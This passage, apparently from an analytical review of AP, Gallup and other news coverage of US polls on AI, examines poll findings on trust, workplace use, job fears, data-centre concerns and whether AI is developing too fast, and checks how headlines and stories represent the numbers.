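| September 2024 | Ali Swenson | AP-NORC with USAFacts | 29 July–8 August 2024 | 1,019 adults | ±4.0 |
| January 2026 | Matt O'Brien | Gallup | 30 October–13 November 2025 | 22,368 workers | ±1.0 |
| April 2026 | Matt O'Brien | Gallup | 4–19 February 2026 | 23,717 workers | ±0.9 |
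| September 2026 | Adithi Ramakrishnan | AP-NORC with the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago | 6–24 July 2026 | 3,424 adults | ±2.2 |
| October 2026 | Barbara Ortutay | AP-NORC | 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 adults | ±2.9 |

### Trust and use before 2026

Two months before the 2024 presidential election, Swenson and Sanders (2024) reported in *Most Americans don't trust AI, chatbots or search results* that about two-thirds of adults were not very or not at all confident that AI tools gave reliable, factual information. Only 8 percent thought chatbots' answers were always or often based on facts. The story opens with a man who used AI despite distrusting it. Jim Duggan, a 68-year-old from Alabama, drafted marketing emails with ChatGPT almost every day but would never have asked it about the election.

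About 4 in 10 adults expected AI to make accurate election information harder to find, and 16 percent expected it to make this easier. The story describes another 4 in 10 as people who "aren't sure", but they did give an opinion, which was that AI would make it neither easier nor harder. Interviewing ended on 8 August, according to the method note in ABC News' copy of the story, *Most Americans don't trust AI-powered election information*. A warning that several secretaries of state gave that month about false election information from X's chatbot could therefore have influenced only some of the answers.

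It is unclear whether Sanders worked on the AP's July 2025 story about how people use AI, because the copy on Cheddar, a news site, has no byline. The poll behind it is still useful as a measure of how far AI had spread before the more worried stories of 2026. The topline from AP-NORC (2025) gives the question as "About how often do you use artificial intelligence (AI) for each of the following?" and shows that people could also say they did not know. NORC put it to 1,437 adults between 10 and 14 July 2025. These are the answers for four of the eight uses:

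| Use of AI | At least daily | Several times a week | Less often | Never | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 22% | 19% | 19% | 29% | 10% |
| Coming up with ideas | 12% | 10% | 18% | 52% | 8% |
| Work tasks | 11% | 9% | 17% | 54% | 8% |
| Companionship | 6% | 3% | 7% | 75% | 8% |

The story's main finding was that 60 percent of adults use AI to find information at least some of the time. That total includes the 19 percent who did so less than several times a week, and only 22 percent searched with AI every day. AP-NORC's *Young adults are leading the way in AI adoption* (2025) describes the 60 percent as people who had "ever" searched with AI, which is harder to misread. The figure could also be too low. According to the story, Google puts AI-written answers above its ordinary results, and people may not realise they are using AI when they read them.

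The story cited the lower figure for work, about 4 in 10, as a sign that AI assistants had not yet affected most livelihoods. But the exact figure, 37 percent, is a share of all adults, and only 62 percent of the sample had a job. If everyone who used AI for work tasks was employed, they made up about 60 percent of workers (37 ÷ 62). Some were probably students or job seekers, so the true share was lower, but it could easily have been half.

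Among adults under 30, 74 percent searched with AI. About 6 in 10 of them had used it to come up with ideas, compared with 2 in 10 adults aged 60 or older.

### AI at work

Gallup's workforce surveys avoid the problem with the 37 percent figure because they cover only people with jobs. Like AmeriSpeak, the Gallup Panel is probability-based. O'Brien and Sanders (2026) reported in *Meet a 70-year-old Home Depot store associate who uses AI* that 12 percent of workers used AI daily in late 2025. About a quarter used it at least a few times a week, and nearly half at least a few times a year. Among technology workers, about 6 in 10 used it at least a few times a week, though growth in that industry showed signs of levelling off. When Gallup first asked in 2023, 21 percent of workers used AI at least occasionally.

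The man in that Fortune headline is Gene Walinski, who consults an AI assistant on his own phone about once an hour to answer customers' questions about electrical supplies. He isn't typical of the 22,368 workers surveyed, since few of them use AI every day and AI use is less common in retail than in office work. The headline on the Associated Press' copy, *How Americans are using AI at work* (2026), describes the survey better.

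The January story reported that few workers thought they would lose their jobs to technology. Half said it was "not at all likely" within five years, down from about 6 in 10 in 2023. The story also quoted Sam Manning, a researcher who has tried to identify the workers who would cope worst if they lost their jobs. He estimates that about 6.1 million Americans, most of them women in clerical and administrative jobs, are heavily exposed to AI and have few savings or transferable skills.

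By April, the emphasis had moved to resistance and alarm. *Why some workers are embracing AI while others won't use it* (O'Brien and Sanders, 2026) drew on Gallup's February survey, in which about 3 in 10 workers used AI at least a few times a week. Eighteen percent thought it very or somewhat likely that technology would eliminate their job within five years, up from 15 percent in 2025. If the 2025 sample was about as large, this small increase was almost certainly real, because chance could explain a change of little more than one point. Still, more than 8 in 10 workers did not think they would lose their job this way. The question covered "new technology, automation, robots or AI", so the 18 percent also included workers who were worried about technology other than AI, such as warehouse robots.

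People seem to worry more about jobs in general than about their own. The April story cites a March Fox News poll in which about 6 in 10 registered voters expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created over the next five years, but about 7 in 10 of those with a job were not very or not at all concerned about losing it to AI. O'Brien and Sanders included both results, although a reporter could have written an alarming story from the first or a reassuring one from the second.

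Gallup also asked people why they did not use the AI tools available at work. The most common reason, given by 46 percent, was that they preferred to keep working the way they already did. About 4 in 10 said they were ethically opposed to AI, and similar shares were worried about data privacy or did not think AI could help with their work.

Fortune ran *‘I don’t need help’* (O'Brien and Sanders, 2026) under a headline about "AI resisters who smell their own extinction", which fits neither the poll nor the people in the story. *‘I don’t need help’* reports that fear of losing a job was less of a reason for avoiding AI. The title quotes Thuy Pisone, a contract administrator who uses AI every week but prefers to make her own PowerPoint slides. Scott Segal, a social worker who does expect AI to replace him, uses it regularly and has asked chatbots for advice on saving for retirement.

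### Data centres and the environment

*Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, September 2026) has the clearest evidence of growing worry. It reported that 53 percent of adults were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41 percent a year earlier. Only about 3 in 10 were that concerned about meat production or air travel.

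For this poll, NORC combined interviews from AmeriSpeak with others from opt-in online panels, the kind of source Sanders used at YouGov. It used its own calibration method, TrueNorth, to correct for bias from the opt-in part, so the published margin of ±2.2 points depends partly on how well that correction works. Chance is still very unlikely to explain a 12-point rise, because even if the 2025 poll had a margin of ±4 points, the margin on the change would be only about 4.6. A change of method between the two years could account for some of the rise, but the story's method note describes only the 2026 sample.

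Much of the increase came from Democrats. About two-thirds of them were highly concerned in 2026, up from about half in 2025. The 2026 figure for Republicans was about 4 in 10. PBS News ran the story as *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026), although the parties were some 25 points apart on concern about AI's effect on the environment. The headline fits another of the poll's findings, that about 6 in 10 Americans, including most Democrats and most Republicans, supported limiting the number of new data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs.

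Ramakrishnan and Sanders also asked experts how well founded the worries were. Fengqi You, an engineer at Cornell University, called data centres' water use "nationally modest but potentially locally decisive", meaning that one large site can strain a small town's supply. The story also cites a forecast from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that data centres could use 11.8 percent of U.S. electricity by 2030.

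### Too fast, and under whose control

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 8 October 2026) reported that 64 percent of adults thought AI was developing "too fast", 27 percent thought the pace "about right" and 8 percent "too slow". In AP-NORC's summary of the same poll, Labow reported that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought the pace too fast. This 22-point gap is much too large for chance to explain. Labow also specified that people were judging AI technology in the United States, which the AP story leaves out.

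Other pollsters have found similar majorities. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 percent said "too fast" in a February survey, while 19 percent called the pace about right, 2 percent said it was too slow and 16 percent were "not sure". The share saying "too fast" therefore doesn't seem to depend on whether undecided people can answer "not sure", but AP-NORC's 27 percent for "about right" may include many people with no firm view. The highest figure, 71 percent, comes from an Economist/YouGov poll that Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported in May.

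The polls differ on age. Ortutay and Sanders wrote that people under 30 were more concerned about the pace of AI development than people aged 60 or older. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that voters aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to say "too fast". Fox asked registered voters about the use of AI, while AP-NORC asked all adults about its development, which may account for some of the difference. If the AP-NORC result is right, the age group that used AI most in 2025 was also the more worried one in 2026, so unfamiliarity is a poor explanation for the worry.

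About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Most also gave that rating to economic growth and to limiting environmental harm. About half gave it to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with countries like China. People could rate every goal highly, so these figures don't show which goals they would give up for others. Few people would reject "human control" as a goal, and it can mean anything from preventing a machine takeover to having a person check a loan decision.

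The AP's interviews showed that people can be uneasy about AI for different reasons, which AP-NORC's percentages could not have shown. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, brought up the film *Terminator*, in which robots turn on humanity, but his main concern was that self-driving trucks would take his job. Kelly Opp, a Republican in New Mexico, worried that AI would make people lazy and weaken their personal connections, but its speed did not bother her.

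The AP story and Labow's summary also present the poll in different contexts. Labow introduces it with the midterm elections and reports that few people were using AI to prepare for them. Twenty-one percent had used it, or planned to, to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, and 10 percent to decide whom to vote for. Ortutay and Sanders left these figures out, although Sanders had covered AI and election information in 2024. They wrote instead about the risk that powerful models could escape human control, the AI company leaders who were calling for a slowdown, and President Trump's opposition to one. This makes the story more useful to someone following the policy debate, but it puts the 64 percent figure next to the proposed slowdown, which was not mentioned in the question about pace.

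Neither party had an advantage on AI. Labow reports that 23 percent of adults trusted the Democrats more, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more and 39 percent trusted neither. According to the AP story, nearly 2 in 10 trusted both equally, and only about half of each party's own supporters thought their side was better. When Fox News (2026) asked registered voters in April which party would handle AI better, 51 percent chose the Democrats and 46 percent the Republicans. The parties are almost level in both polls, but almost everyone in the Fox poll chose one of them, while more than half of the AP-NORC sample trusted neither or both equally. Much of the support in Fox's figures is therefore probably weak. An NBC News poll of registered voters, which The Washington Times (2026) reported in March, also found distrust of both parties on AI.

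### Why "too fast" is not support for a pause

Someone who says that AI is developing too fast might want a pause, but might equally want stricter rules, help for people who lose their jobs, or less AI in schools, all of which are possible while development continues. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah whom the AP interviewed, criticised Trump for refusing to regulate AI companies and wanted better protection for children. She also regularly uses AI to create assignments, and the story does not quote her calling for AI development to stop.

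A pause would also have drawbacks, and people could say AI was developing too fast without accepting them. If 64 percent of adults in the poll thought AI was developing too fast and more than 50 percent thought it highly important to grow the economy, at least 14 percent must have given both answers (64 + 50 − 100), which is more than a fifth of the "too fast" group. Some of them would probably still support a pause, but others might change their minds if a pollster told them it could slow growth or help China catch up.

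To measure support for a pause, a pollster has to specify who would stop, what they would stop doing, and for how long. The closest question in Sanders's AI stories, from July 2026, was about limiting new data centres, which about 6 in 10 adults supported. Fewer data centres would probably slow AI down, but people can support the limit for other reasons. A majority were highly concerned about the effect of data centres on local electricity prices or water supplies.

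A poll from October 2026 included a direct question about a pause, though only on building data centres. Chalfant (2026), in *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds*, reported for the news site Semafor that support for statewide moratoriums on data centres softened if AI companies promised to pay the related electricity costs and reduce the local environmental impact. Neither promise would slow AI development, so some of the support for a moratorium must have come from people worried about their bills and surroundings rather than the speed of AI.
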